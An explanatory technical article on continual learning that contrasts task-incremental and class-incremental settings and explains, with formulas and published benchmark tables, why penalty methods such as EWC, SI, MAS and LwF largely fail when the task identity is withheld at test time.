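# Task-incremental and class-incremental continual learning, and why regularisation methods fail when one task keeps growing

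## The two settings, the output layer and the penalty methods

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives in stages, with little or no access to the data from earlier stages. Ordinary neural network training draws examples at random from the whole dataset until the network does well on all of it. Many applications rule this out. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, describe a diagnostic system that one hospital develops on its own patients and a second hospital refines on others, while the first group's records may not leave the first hospital. In other cases the old data is proprietary, was never recorded, or, as Li and Hoiem (2016) point out in *Learning without Forgetting*, is too cumbersome to go through again for every new task.

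A network that trains on such stages in sequence tends to lose its earlier abilities abruptly, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters (the weights on the connections between units, and the biases). Training adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures the error on the current examples. After training on a first task A, the parameters give a low loss on A. Training on a second task B then changes them to lower the loss on B, which contains no term for A. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, attribute the forgetting to changes in weights that matter for A. They add that the problem does not arise when examples from both tasks are interleaved, because training then optimises the weights for both at once. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual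 Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, illustrate training as a path through parameter space. Another point near the end of the path has a small loss on both tasks, but plain training on B misses it.

Experimenters compare every method with two reference points. The fine-tuning baseline, the usual lower reference, trains on the tasks in order with no protection against forgetting. Joint training trains on the data of all tasks at once, which continual learning has to do without, so it serves as an upper reference rather than a competing method. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) calls the two "none" and "joint", while *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (Maltoni and Lomonaco, 2019) calls them "naive" and "cumulative".

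### Split MNIST and the two questions

The field's standard toy problem is Split MNIST. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Zenke and colleagues split it into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. A task here is one stage of the training sequence with its own set of classes. The network trains on each pair in turn and loses access to that pair's images before training on the next. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 256 units in the original experiment and of 400 units in later experiments by van de Ven and colleagues and in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Van de Ven's group also pairs the digits at random for each run, so that no result depends on one particular order.

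Testing covers all five tasks. Suppose the test image shows a 2. In task-incremental learning, the model also receives the task identity (here, the second task), so it only has to decide whether the digit is a 2 or a 3. In class-incremental learning, the model receives only the image and has to decide which of the ten digits it shows. The training images, their order and the hidden layers can be the same in both settings, but chance accuracy is 50% in task-incremental learning and 10% in class-incremental learning.

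Van de Ven and colleagues define the settings by the function that the model has to learn. Write $X$ for the set of possible inputs, $C$ for the set of tasks and $Y$ for the labels within a task. (Their own word for a task is "context", because "task" carries several meanings in this literature.) Task-incremental learning asks for a function

$$f: X \times C \to Y,$$

from an input and a task to a label. Class-incremental learning asks for

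$$f: X \to C \times Y,$$

from an input to a task and a label together. In Split MNIST, $C$ has five members and $Y$ has two, so the pairs in $C \times Y$ are just the ten digits, and most class-incremental systems output the digit directly without ever naming a task. A third setting, domain-incremental learning, withholds the task identity but uses the same labels in every task, as when the only question about any digit is whether it is odd or even.

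The second formula shows that a class-incremental model has to tell apart the classes inside each task and also place the input in the right task. *Three types of incremental learning* illustrates this in its supplementary notes with a model that learns cats and chickens first, then dogs and ducks. With the task identity, the model only has to choose between cat and chicken, or between dog and duck. Without it, the model has to choose among all four animals, so it must distinguish a cat from a dog although no training stage contained both. Adding a separate component that guesses the task and then hands over to a task-incremental model doesn't avoid this problem. According to the same notes, guessing the task is a function from $X$ to $C$, which is itself a class-incremental problem, since the component also has to separate groups of images that never arrived together.

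The information available at test time defines the settings. During training, the algorithm usually has access to the boundaries between tasks in both settings. Several of the methods below depend on this because they do some of their bookkeeping at each boundary.

Maltoni and Lomonaco make nearly the same distinction using different terms. In their multi-task scenario, one model learns a number of isolated tasks, and its accuracy is measured separately on each. Such a model cannot sort an unknown digit into one of ten classes unless an oracle first identifies the task. In their single-incremental-task scenario, new classes are added to a single classification problem, and the model has to distinguish them from all the earlier ones. They consider this scenario usually harder because the model still forgets and must also discriminate between classes that it typically never sees together. Class-incremental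 learning is the best-known case of a single incremental task, but a later batch may also bring new images of old classes, in other poses or lighting, or a mixture of old and new classes. Maltoni and Lomonaco consider those cases often closer to practice, but they restrict their experiments to new classes because most published work does the same.

The term "disjoint tasks" has caused confusion because papers use it in two senses. Maltoni and Lomonaco use it for the multi-task scenario, and describe class-incremental learning as the case where the tasks are *not* disjoint. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, also speak of a sequence of disjoint tasks, but they explain that the category labels do not overlap, and Farquhar and Gal likewise call the sets of classes disjoint. In this sense, Split MNIST consists of disjoint tasks in both settings, since no digit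 belongs to two pairs. Hsu and colleagues return to the narrower sense, using "disjoint" only for output spaces that the task identity keeps separate. It is safest to apply "disjoint" only to the sets of classes, which are disjoint in both settings, and to distinguish the settings by whether the task identity is given at test time.

### What the setting does to the output layer

The last layer of a classifier, its output layer or head, has one unit per class. Each unit computes a raw score, the logit $z_o$ of class $o$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

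$$p(o \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The denominator sums over the competing classes. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of one class can rise only if that of at least one other class in the sum falls. Much of the difference between the two settings comes from which classes the sum includes.

A multi-head network has a separate output layer for each task. For Split MNIST, that makes five heads of two units each, all fed by the same hidden layers. While the network trains on 2s and 3s, only the units for 2 and 3 enter the softmax, so an image of a 2 does not change the weights of the units for 0 and 1 through the classification loss. At test time, the task identity selects the head, and the network chooses only between that head's two digits. Zenke and colleagues used this design, computing the loss only for the current task's digits, to avoid what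 they call crosstalk between digits at the readout layer, which arises because the mix of labels changes during training.

A single-head network has one output layer for all classes. On Split MNIST this layer has ten units, and the softmax sum includes the units for 0 and 1 even while the network trains on 2s and 3s. The loss on an image of a 2 therefore falls when the logit for 2 rises or the logits for 0 and 1 fall. This stage contains no images of 0 or 1 to raise those logits again. At test time all ten logits go through one softmax, so the score for 1, fitted when the network had seen only 0s and 1s, is compared with the score for 8, fitted several stages later on other images.

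A single head can expand, so that only the classes seen so far compete, or all ten units can compete from the first stage. Maltoni and Lomonaco describe the expanding version. Van de Ven and colleagues kept every unit active throughout, because the probabilistic justification of the parameter penalties requires it, and found that the choice made little difference in their experiments.

The labels "single-head" and "multi-head" are used loosely. Farquhar and Gal distinguish two strengths of multi-heading. According to them, most papers restrict the prediction to the current task's two digits, and some also train only that task's head. Under the weaker form, a network can therefore train with all ten digits competing but choose between only two at test time. *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture* (2024) addresses this ambiguity by defining both terms through the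 loss. In its single-head condition, neither the network nor the training algorithm receives any information about the current task, and the loss is a softmax over all possible classes. In its multi-head condition, the network still gets no task label as an input, but the loss and the evaluation consider only the classes possible in the current task. A mask over one layer of ten units achieves this without five physically separate heads.

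A task identity can be used for more than selecting a separate head. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* calls the number of heads a matter of architecture, whereas the settings concern the conditions under which a model is evaluated. If the task identity is known, one can also switch off a different random subset of hidden units for each task, or keep a small separate network per task. Separate networks share no parameters, so they forget nothing. Forgetting is therefore avoidable by construction in the task-incremental setting, but separate networks increase the total size and prevent tasks from sharing knowledge.

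### Penalties on changing the parameters

Penalty methods, which the literature also calls regularisation methods, keep one network and leave its structure mostly alone. They add a term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \text{penalty}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the current task. The penalty takes the place of the old data. It is small as long as the network stays close to what it was at the end of the previous task, and it grows as the network moves away. The methods differ in how they measure the distance. A parameter penalty measures it between old and new parameters, an output penalty between old and new outputs.

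Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known parameter penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues observe that many parameter settings give the same performance. A large network has more parameters than a task needs, so some good solution for task B probably lies close to the solution already found for task A. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, describes each task as a region of acceptable solutions and training as a search for a point where all the regions overlap. EWC looks for such a point in three steps.

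First the network trains on task A in the usual way, and the method saves the resulting parameters, $\theta^*$. Next it estimates how much each parameter matters to A. The measure is the Fisher information, which captures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that parameter. For parameter $k$, over the $N$ training examples of the task,

$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p(o \mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(o \mid x)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2,$$

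with everything evaluated at $\theta^*$. The inner sum runs over the classes that competed during training, so it has two terms per image in a multi-head version of Split MNIST and ten in the single-head version of van de Ven's group. Finally the network trains on task B with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta^*_k)^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive this loss from Bayes' rule and compare the penalty to springs of differing stiffness, each pulling one parameter back to its old value. If one weight has $F_k = 4$ and another has $F_k = 0.04$, moving each by 0.5 adds $0.5\lambda$ to the loss for the first and $0.005\lambda$ for the second, so training on B will mostly change the second weight. L2 regularisation, an older technique, gives every spring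 the same stiffness. It therefore holds weights that matter little to the old task as firmly as those that matter a lot, which leaves little room to learn B.

When a third task arrives, the network has two sets of old parameter values to stay close to. EWC can keep a separate penalty for each earlier task, but must then store a set of importances and a set of old parameters for each one. It can also merge the penalties, because a sum of quadratic penalties is also quadratic. Maltoni and Lomonaco use a merged version that adds up the importances and penalises distance from only the most recent parameters, reasoning that these already reflect the constraints from all earlier stages. Storage then stays at two numbers per parameter, however many tasks follow. For the network that Hsu and colleagues use on Split MNIST, that is about 1.1 million numbers, which take as much space as about 1,100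 training images stored at 32 bits per pixel.

In the merged version, the summed importances can only grow, which can make training unstable. At each step of gradient descent, the penalty moves a weight back towards its anchor by a fraction $\eta\lambda F_k$ of its distance, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the training step. Once that fraction exceeds one, the weight overshoots the anchor, and training may diverge. Maltoni and Lomonaco therefore average the importances over the batches and clip them at a maximum $F_{\max}$, which caps the usable strength at $\lambda = 1/(\eta F_{\max})$. They acknowledge that averaging halves the importance of a weight that was vital to the first batch but irrelevant to the second. A low enough $F_{\max}$ compensates, because the halved importance can still reach it.

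Synaptic intelligence, or SI, uses the same kind of spring and computes the stiffness differently. Zenke and colleagues object that the exact Fisher calculation needs a separate phase at the end of each task and a sum over all output classes, whose cost grows with their number. It also looks only at the final point of training. SI collects importance along the whole path. At every training step, each parameter changes by some amount $\Delta\theta_k(t)$ while the loss has some slope $g_k(t)$ in that parameter. The product of the two approximates what this one parameter contributed to the change in the loss, and SI keeps a running total with the sign reversed, so that a drop in the loss counts as positive:

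$$\omega_k = -\sum_t g_k(t)\,\Delta\theta_k(t).$$

With very small steps and exact gradients, the totals of all parameters add up to the whole drop in the loss during the task. At the end of the task SI divides each total by the square of the distance $\Delta_k$ that the parameter has travelled since the task began, and adds the result to a cumulative importance:

$$\Omega_k = \sum_{\text{old tasks}} \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}.$$

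The small constant $\xi$ prevents a division by zero for parameters that have hardly moved. The loss on the next task is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + c\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k - \theta^*_k)^2,$$

with $\theta^*$ the parameters at the end of the previous task and $c$ the strength. The division gives the penalty a concrete meaning. After one task, with $c = 1$ and $\xi$ negligible, dragging a parameter all the way back to where it started costs exactly $\omega_k$, as much as its journey had gained. Zenke and colleagues prove this match for two tasks only and rely on experiments for longer sequences.

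SI stores the cumulative importances and the latest old parameters, again two numbers per parameter, plus the running totals during a task. It needs hardly any extra computation, because training already computes the gradients and updates. However, training estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, and the noise tends to inflate the totals, so $c$ usually has to be smaller than one. Aljundi and colleagues raise another objection for networks pretrained on a large dataset, as most practical image classifiers are. Some weights in such a network may be in constant use without moving much, and SI will underestimate their importance.

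Their own method, memory aware synapses or MAS, leaves the loss out of the importance measure altogether. At the end of training the network sits near a minimum of the loss, where the slopes of the loss are close to zero and carry little information. The outputs are not at a minimum, so their slopes remain informative. MAS takes the network after training, feeds it $N$ data points $x_n$, and measures how strongly a small change in each parameter would change the output $F(x_n;\theta)$:

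$$\Omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert F(x_n;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_k}\right|.$$

The squared length of the output vector stands in for the separate outputs, so that one backward pass per example suffices instead of one per class. The loss on a new task then has the familiar form,

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k - \theta^*_k)^2,$$

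and after each task MAS adds the new importances to the old. No label appears in the formula for $\Omega_k$. The method can therefore compute importance on any unlabelled images, including those the system meets in use. Aljundi and colleagues have in mind something like a fixed surveillance camera, which always sees the same kind of view and could afford to forget the rest.

All three methods thus protect parameter values, and each method weights them by its own estimate of what the old tasks need. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) ranks the methods by how much they keep about the past. EWC keeps the most, with a separate quadratic term for every task; SI combines the tasks into one term but weights each contribution by how far the parameter moved; MAS only adds the importances. The ranking applies to EWC in its original form. Quadratic terms add up to a single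 quadratic, so the separate terms preserve only the position of each old anchor beyond the summed importances. Maltoni and Lomonaco's merged version discards those positions.

### A penalty on changing the outputs

Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the network's outputs steady while letting its parameters change freely. Li and Hoiem argue that many small parameter changes can add up to a large change in the output, so constraining each parameter protects the network's behaviour only indirectly. Because the old images are no longer available, LwF checks the outputs on the new images instead.

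Li and Hoiem begin with a network that already classifies, say, the thousand object categories of the ImageNet collection, and want to add bird species. They divide its parameters into a shared part, which is everything below the output layer, and the output layer of the old task. Before any training on birds, they run each bird picture through the old network and record the probabilities it assigns to the thousand old categories. They then add output units for the birds, with random starting weights. In a warm-up phase only these new weights train. After that all the parameters train together, on the sum of a classification loss for the birds and a penalty for departing from the recorded answers:

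$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded probability of old category $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the current one. The dashes mark softened probabilities, which are each raised to the power $1/T$ and then rescaled to sum to one. With the temperature $T = 2$, which Li and Hoiem use, recorded probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Softening gives the smaller probabilities more weight, which preserves more of the old network's predictions about the less likely categories. This technique, known as knowledge distillation, is usually used to train a small network to imitate a large one, but in LwF a network is trained to imitate its own earlier state. Li and Hoiem found that other measures of similarity work about as well.

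With several earlier tasks, the penalty becomes a sum. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) applies one distillation term to each earlier head, keeps $T = 2$, and weights distillation equally with the new classification loss. The recorded answers come from the network just before it starts the new task, so the second stage of Split MNIST uses answers from the network after stage one, and the fifth stage uses answers from the network after stage four. The penalty therefore also preserves any drift that has occurred by then.

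LwF stores no importances. It needs one extra forward pass over the new data and room to store the resulting probabilities, one per image and old class, until the current stage ends. Keeping a copy of the old network instead would work equally well. The method's weakness is that it protects the network's behaviour only on the new images, which Li and Hoiem concede may be a poor sample of the old task. In Split MNIST, the penalty during the second stage preserves the probabilities the network assigns to 0 and 1 when given images of 2s and 3s, but this does not guarantee that it will still classify actual 0s and 1s correctly.

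The setting changes LwF more visibly than it changes the parameter penalties. In a multi-head network, each distillation term uses a separate softmax over the classes of one old task, which excludes the new classes. In the single-head implementation by van de Ven and colleagues, the softmax in the distillation term covers all classes, old and new. Maltoni and Lomonaco replace the distillation term with an ordinary cross-entropy and show that the two parts of the loss then merge into a single target for each image, with weight $1-\lambda$ on the true label and $\lambda$ on the old network's recorded output. They increase $\lambda$ as the proportion of past examples grows. On Split MNIST, whose digits are about equally frequent, the simplest form of their rule gives $\lambda = 1/2$ at the second stage, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. At the last stage, four fifths of the target for an image of an 8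 would come from a network that had never trained on an 8.

### Why protection can be enough when the model receives the task identity

After the first stage, a multi-head network can tell apart the first pair of digits, 0 and 1, which is all the final test measures for these images. The network has nothing more to learn about 0s and 1s, so later stages can only damage this ability, and a method only needs to prevent that damage. Li and Hoiem state the limiting case, in which the old head gives exactly the same outputs as before on all relevant images and accuracy on the old task is therefore unchanged.

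The multi-head layout also limits how later training can damage earlier tasks. A later task's classification loss does not affect the old head's weights, so it can harm the old answers only by changing the shared layers, which are where a penalty has most to protect. Some changes to those layers are harmless. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on which of their two logits is larger, so it stays the same if later training raises both by the same amount. How they compare with the logits for 8 and 9 does not matter, because no test compares them.

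The new task gets a fresh head that can adapt to whatever features the shared layers provide. At one extreme, the shared layers are frozen and only the new head is trained. Li and Hoiem call this feature extraction. It leaves the old task untouched but typically does worse on the new one, because the frozen features do not fully suit it. A penalty method sits between that extreme and free fine-tuning. It lets the shared layers change, mainly in directions that seem unimportant for the old tasks. Whether this succeeds depends on conditions that no penalty can guarantee. The tasks' regions of good solutions have to overlap, which Aich states as an assumption. The importance estimates of EWC, SI or MAS have to be roughly right, and for LwF the new images have to resemble the old ones enough to stand in for them.

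If the conditions hold, the network ends up with five good two-way classifiers. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly describes multi-headed learning as learning several functions with overlapping parameters, and points out that a network can succeed at it without learning how the labels depend on the images across the combined dataset. A ten-way classifier must also learn this relationship. For instance, it has to tell a 1 from a 2, but after the first two stages of Split MNIST, a penalty can't preserve that distinction because no earlier state of the network contains it.

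## Controlled comparisons with and without task identity at test time

Several groups have run the same penalty methods on the same images with and without the task identity to measure how much worse they perform without it. Van de Ven and colleagues published the most complete comparison in 2022, testing twelve methods and the two baselines.

### Twelve methods on two datasets

The comparisons used Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 consists of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class, split into ten tasks of ten classes. The network for the photographs was larger than the one for the MNIST digits, with five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by two hidden layers of 2,000 units. The convolutional layers were trained beforehand on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten other classes, and then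 frozen because every method did about as well or better that way, so only the upper layers could forget anything on CIFAR-100.

Both settings used the same number of training steps per task. The network had one head per task when the task identity was available at test time and a single head otherwise. The group chose the penalty strengths by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best. They repeated each Split MNIST experiment 20 times and each CIFAR-100 experiment 10 times, reshuffling the classes each time.

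The table gives the final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over all tasks. Methods that store old images kept 100 per class, which on CIFAR-100 is a fifth of the training data. Several others train a generative model, a network that learns to produce examples resembling its training data. These methods used up to three times as many parameters as the rest.

| Method | How it works | Split MNIST, task identity known | Split MNIST, unknown | Split CIFAR-100, task identity known | Split CIFAR-100, unknown |
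|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No protection | 84.32 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 7.71 |
| Joint training | All data at once | 99.67 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 49.78 |
| Separate networks | One small network per task | 99.57 | – | 76.83 | – |
| XdG | Switches off different hidden units for each task | 99.10 | – | 69.86 | – |
| EWC | Parameter penalty | 99.06 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 8.24 |
| SI | Parameter penalty | 99.20 | 21.20 | 74.84 | 8.10 |
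| LwF | Output penalty on new images | 99.60 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 25.57 |
| FROMP | Output penalty on stored old images | 99.12 | 77.38 | – | – |
| DGR | Replays generated images | 99.50 | 90.35 | 71.40 | 9.67 |
| BI-R | Extends DGR; on CIFAR-100 it replays hidden features | 99.61 | 94.41 | 79.14 | 25.81 |
| ER | Replays stored images | 98.98 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 37.57 |
| A-GEM | Blocks updates that raise the loss on stored images | 98.54 | 65.10 | 73.30 | 20.38 |
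| Generative classifier | One generative model per class; the best fit wins | – | 93.82 | – | 46.83 |
| iCaRL | Picks the class whose stored images have the nearest average features | – | 92.49 | – | 37.83 |

Separate networks and XdG have no entry for testing without task identity because they need it to select their components. The group tested the last two methods only without task identity, and could not run FROMP on CIFAR-100 because it required too much computation. The standard errors are below one point except for A-GEM without task identity, where they are 3.6 points on the digits and 1.5 on the photographs.

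When the task identity is known, every method beats fine-tuning by at least 14 points on the digits and 8 on the photographs, and LwF almost matches joint training on both. When it is unknown, EWC and SI score within 1.5 points of fine-tuning. Methods that use old examples, real or generated, do far better in this setting. The network is large enough for the problem, since joint training brings it to 98.17% on the ten digits. FROMP and LwF both penalise changes in the outputs, but FROMP measures those changes on stored old images and scores 77.38%, against 21.89% for LwF.

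### Why fine-tuning scores 20%

A score of 20% on ten digits is twice the chance rate, which might suggest that the network has kept a little of everything. A simpler account fits the number better. Suppose the network classifies the last pair of digits perfectly and also assigns every other image to one of those two digits. Its accuracy is then zero on four tasks and 100% on the fifth:

$$\frac{0+0+0+0+100}{5} = 20\%.$$

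The fine-tuning score of 19.89% corresponds to 99.45% accuracy on the last pair of digits and 0% on the other four pairs. The same reasoning works on CIFAR-100, where telling ten classes apart within a task is harder and the small separate networks reach 76.83% accuracy. A network with that accuracy on the last of ten tasks and 0% on the others would score 7.7%, and fine-tuning scored 7.71%. EWC improves on fine-tuning by 0.75 points on the digits, with a standard error of 0.52, and by 0.53 points on CIFAR-100.

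Raw accuracies from the two settings are hard to compare, because the model chooses between two digits in one and among ten in the other. On CIFAR-100 even joint training, which has no forgetting to contend with, falls from 78.78% to 49.78% when the choice widens from ten classes to a hundred. A fairer measure is the share of the distance between fine-tuning and joint training that a method covers:

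$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{fine-tuning}}{\text{joint training} - \text{fine-tuning}}.$$

For EWC on Split MNIST with task identity, this is $(99.06-84.32)/(99.67-84.32) = 14.74/15.35$, or 96%. Without task identity it is $(20.64-19.89)/(98.17-19.89) = 0.75/78.28$, or 1%. The same calculation gives these shares for all three penalty methods that store no images:

| Method | Split MNIST, task identity known | Split MNIST, unknown | Split CIFAR-100, task identity known | Split CIFAR-100, unknown |
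|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 96.0% | 1.0% | 85.9% | 1.3% |
| SI | 96.9% | 1.7% | 77.3% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 99.5% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 42.5% |

The parameter penalties lose nearly all of their benefit on both datasets. LwF loses it on the digits but keeps a substantial part on the photographs. One plausible reason is that LwF needs the new images to be a reasonable sample of the old task, a condition Li and Hoiem stated. Photographs of one set of objects probably exercise the outputs for another set better than images of 8s exercise the outputs for 0 and 1. The result also depends on the weight of the penalty. Van de Ven and colleagues report that LwF improved substantially on CIFAR-100 when they weighted its penalty less than in an earlier implementation.

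### Warnings from 2018

Several groups had pointed to the problem four years earlier. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) evaluated EWC and SI in both settings, on the same two splits but with smaller networks. Their version of EWC keeps a single running estimate of the Fisher information. With the task identity, fine-tuning scored 90.3% on Split MNIST, while EWC and SI both scored 99.3% with almost no forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues remark that such results give the impression that the problem is solved. They also point out that, in the extreme case of one class per task, the task identity would be the answer.

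Without the task identity, fine-tuning fell to 38.0%, EWC to 55.8% and SI to 57.6%. On CIFAR-100, EWC fell from 72.8% to 23.1%, SI from 73.2% to 22.8% and fine-tuning from 44.4% to 10.2%. Both penalties still clearly beat fine-tuning. The table has no row for joint training. If joint training would have reached about 98% on the ten digits, as it did in the 2022 comparison, EWC closed about 30% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, rather than 1%. The two studies differ in hidden layer size, batch size and the handling of the output layer, which Chaudhry and colleagues extended with each task, and neither study isolates the cause of the difference in results. The claim that parameter penalties never help in class-incremental learning is therefore too strong, though the penalties stay far below joint training in both studies.

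Chaudhry and colleagues also measured forgetting and intransigence. *Forgetting* is the drop in accuracy on an old task from its best earlier value, averaged over the old tasks. *Intransigence* is a jointly trained network's accuracy on the newest task minus the continual learner's accuracy on that task just after training on it. On Split MNIST without task identity, fine-tuning had a forgetting score of 0.62 and an intransigence score of 0.29, while EWC scored 0.08 and 0.77. A jointly trained network classifies nearly all 8s and 9s correctly, so the EWC network must have recognised only about a fifth of them immediately after training on them. EWC's penalty preserved accuracy on the old digits at the expense of the new ones. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has forgotten old tasks or failed to learn new ones.

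Farquhar and Gal tested EWC and variational continual learning (VCL) on Split MNIST with a single head and saw the more familiar pattern, in which all of each method's accuracy came from the most recent task. VCL is a Bayesian relative of EWC that learns a probability distribution over each weight and uses it as the starting assumption for the next task. A method that replays generated images was nearly perfect in the same test. With separate heads, which were standard in tests at the time, all the methods did about equally well, so the difference would not have shown. The results were much the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as the digits. The penalty methods still failed when the network went through the five tasks several times.

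This was hard to notice partly because different tests went by the same name. As Hsu and colleagues documented, "Split MNIST" could mean five heads with the task identity given, one head that chooses among ten digits, or one head with two outputs that all five tasks share. Experimenters could set up Permuted MNIST, in which each task shows all ten digits with their pixels rearranged in a new fixed order, in the same ways. A reader who compared two published scores for EWC could easily be comparing results from different tests.

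### Other datasets and networks

In 2019, Maltoni and Lomonaco compared the settings on the first six tasks of a benchmark made up of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, followed by groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. After the sixth task, fine-tuning, EWC, SI and LwF each had an average accuracy more than 30 points lower without the task identity. This is weaker evidence against penalties than it appears, because fine-tuning lost as much and removing the task identity raised the number of choices from 10 to 60. Maltoni and Lomonaco also warn that the first task holds half of the examples in the full benchmark, which makes the methods harder to tune when there is a single head.

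*Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) describes an experiment with tasks that look much less alike. The network learned the ten digits of MNIST, then the ten types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, then the ten handwritten Japanese characters in KMNIST. With the task identity it had to choose among ten classes, and without it among all thirty. The experiment included EWC, a variant called EWC-KFAC that approximates the Fisher information more fully, and orthogonal gradient descent, which adjusts the training steps themselves to protect old weights.

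All of these methods did much better than fine-tuning when given the task identity, but hardly better without it, even though the tasks' images are easy for people to tell apart (shoes and digits, for example). EWC-KFAC did somewhat better than the others, but its advantage was unstable, and it remained far below simple replay of 100 stored images per class. In plots of the network's last hidden layer for 200 test images, only replay clearly separated the three datasets. Such plots can mislead because they compress many dimensions into two, but this result agrees with the accuracies. Visible differences between the tasks are evidently not enough if the network is never trained to use them.

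In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared how the methods' accuracy changes as tasks are added. They trained a 32-layer network from scratch on the ten tasks of CIFAR-100, without storing any images, and averaged ten runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on all tasks so far, after the second, fifth and tenth tasks. It includes RWalk, which Chaudhry and colleagues built by combining EWC with SI, and two methods related to LwF. LwM extends LwF, and DMC relies on an additional image collection.

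| Method | Task identity known: after 2 tasks | after 5 | after 10 | Unknown: after 2 tasks | after 5 | after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.8 | 49.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 18.6 | 10.1 |
| EWC | 61.5 | 60.2 | 56.7 | 39.8 | 21.9 | 13.1 |
| SI | 63.8 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 23.5 | 13.6 |
| MAS | 63.4 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 39.9 | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| RWalk | 63.4 | 56.3 | 49.3 | 40.3 | 22.9 | 14.0 |
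| LwF | 72.0 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 55.4 | 41.6 | 30.2 |
| LwM | 74.2 | 76.2 | 70.4 | 57.8 | 37.4 | 21.9 |
| DMC | 71.0 | 72.3 | 66.7 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 25.9 |

After ten tasks, EWC scores 18.4 points above fine-tuning when the task identity is given and 3.0 points above it when it is not. The fine-tuning figure of 10.1% matches a stronger variant of that baseline, which leaves the output weights of old classes unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 7.9%. The results have no row for joint training, so one cannot calculate how much of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training each method closes, but the order of the methods agrees with the 2022 comparison. The four parameter penalties stay close to the baseline, and the three methods that work on outputs do better.

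The LwF row is the most informative. Between the second task and the tenth, its average accuracy rises from 72.0% to 76.6% with the task identity but falls from 55.4% to 30.2% without it. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because the number of classes grows from 20 to 100. Still, a method can keep distinguishing the classes within each task while becoming steadily worse at choosing among all the classes seen so far.

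### Results from 2026

Most of these experiments are several years old, and the penalties now have better implementations and can be used with pretrained networks. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues reran EWC and SI in February 2026 as comparisons for a new method. They also ran online EWC, which merges the penalties from earlier tasks. They used Split MNIST and splits of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. For the two photographic datasets, they trained only one hidden layer and the output layer on top of a frozen, pretrained 18-layer network that turns each image into a list of features. They tuned every method separately for each setting. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over five runs.

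| Method | Split MNIST, task identity known | unknown | Split CIFAR-10, task identity known | unknown | Split Tiny-ImageNet, task identity known | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.1 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 97.2 | 19.8 | 95.5 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 99.2 | 20.2 | 95.9 | 21.2 | 35.5 | 4.8 |
| SI | 97.5 | 19.7 | 92.6 | 19.8 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

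The failure without task identity is as complete as it was in 2022. None of the three penalties closes more than about 2% of the gap to joint training on any dataset. Forgetting in the encoder cannot explain this, because the encoder is frozen. Joint training on the same features reaches 92.2% on CIFAR-10, so the features are sufficient for a classifier to separate all ten classes, but EWC scores only 20.9% with them.

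The results with task identity are less favourable to the penalties than the earlier ones. On Split MNIST, fine-tuning scores 98.1%, which is higher than EWC or SI, and on CIFAR-10 it matches EWC. The penalties do help on Tiny-ImageNet, but EWC closes only 11% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. The fine-tuning baseline used plain stochastic gradient descent, while the other methods used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, so the difference between the rows reflects the optimiser as well as the penalty.

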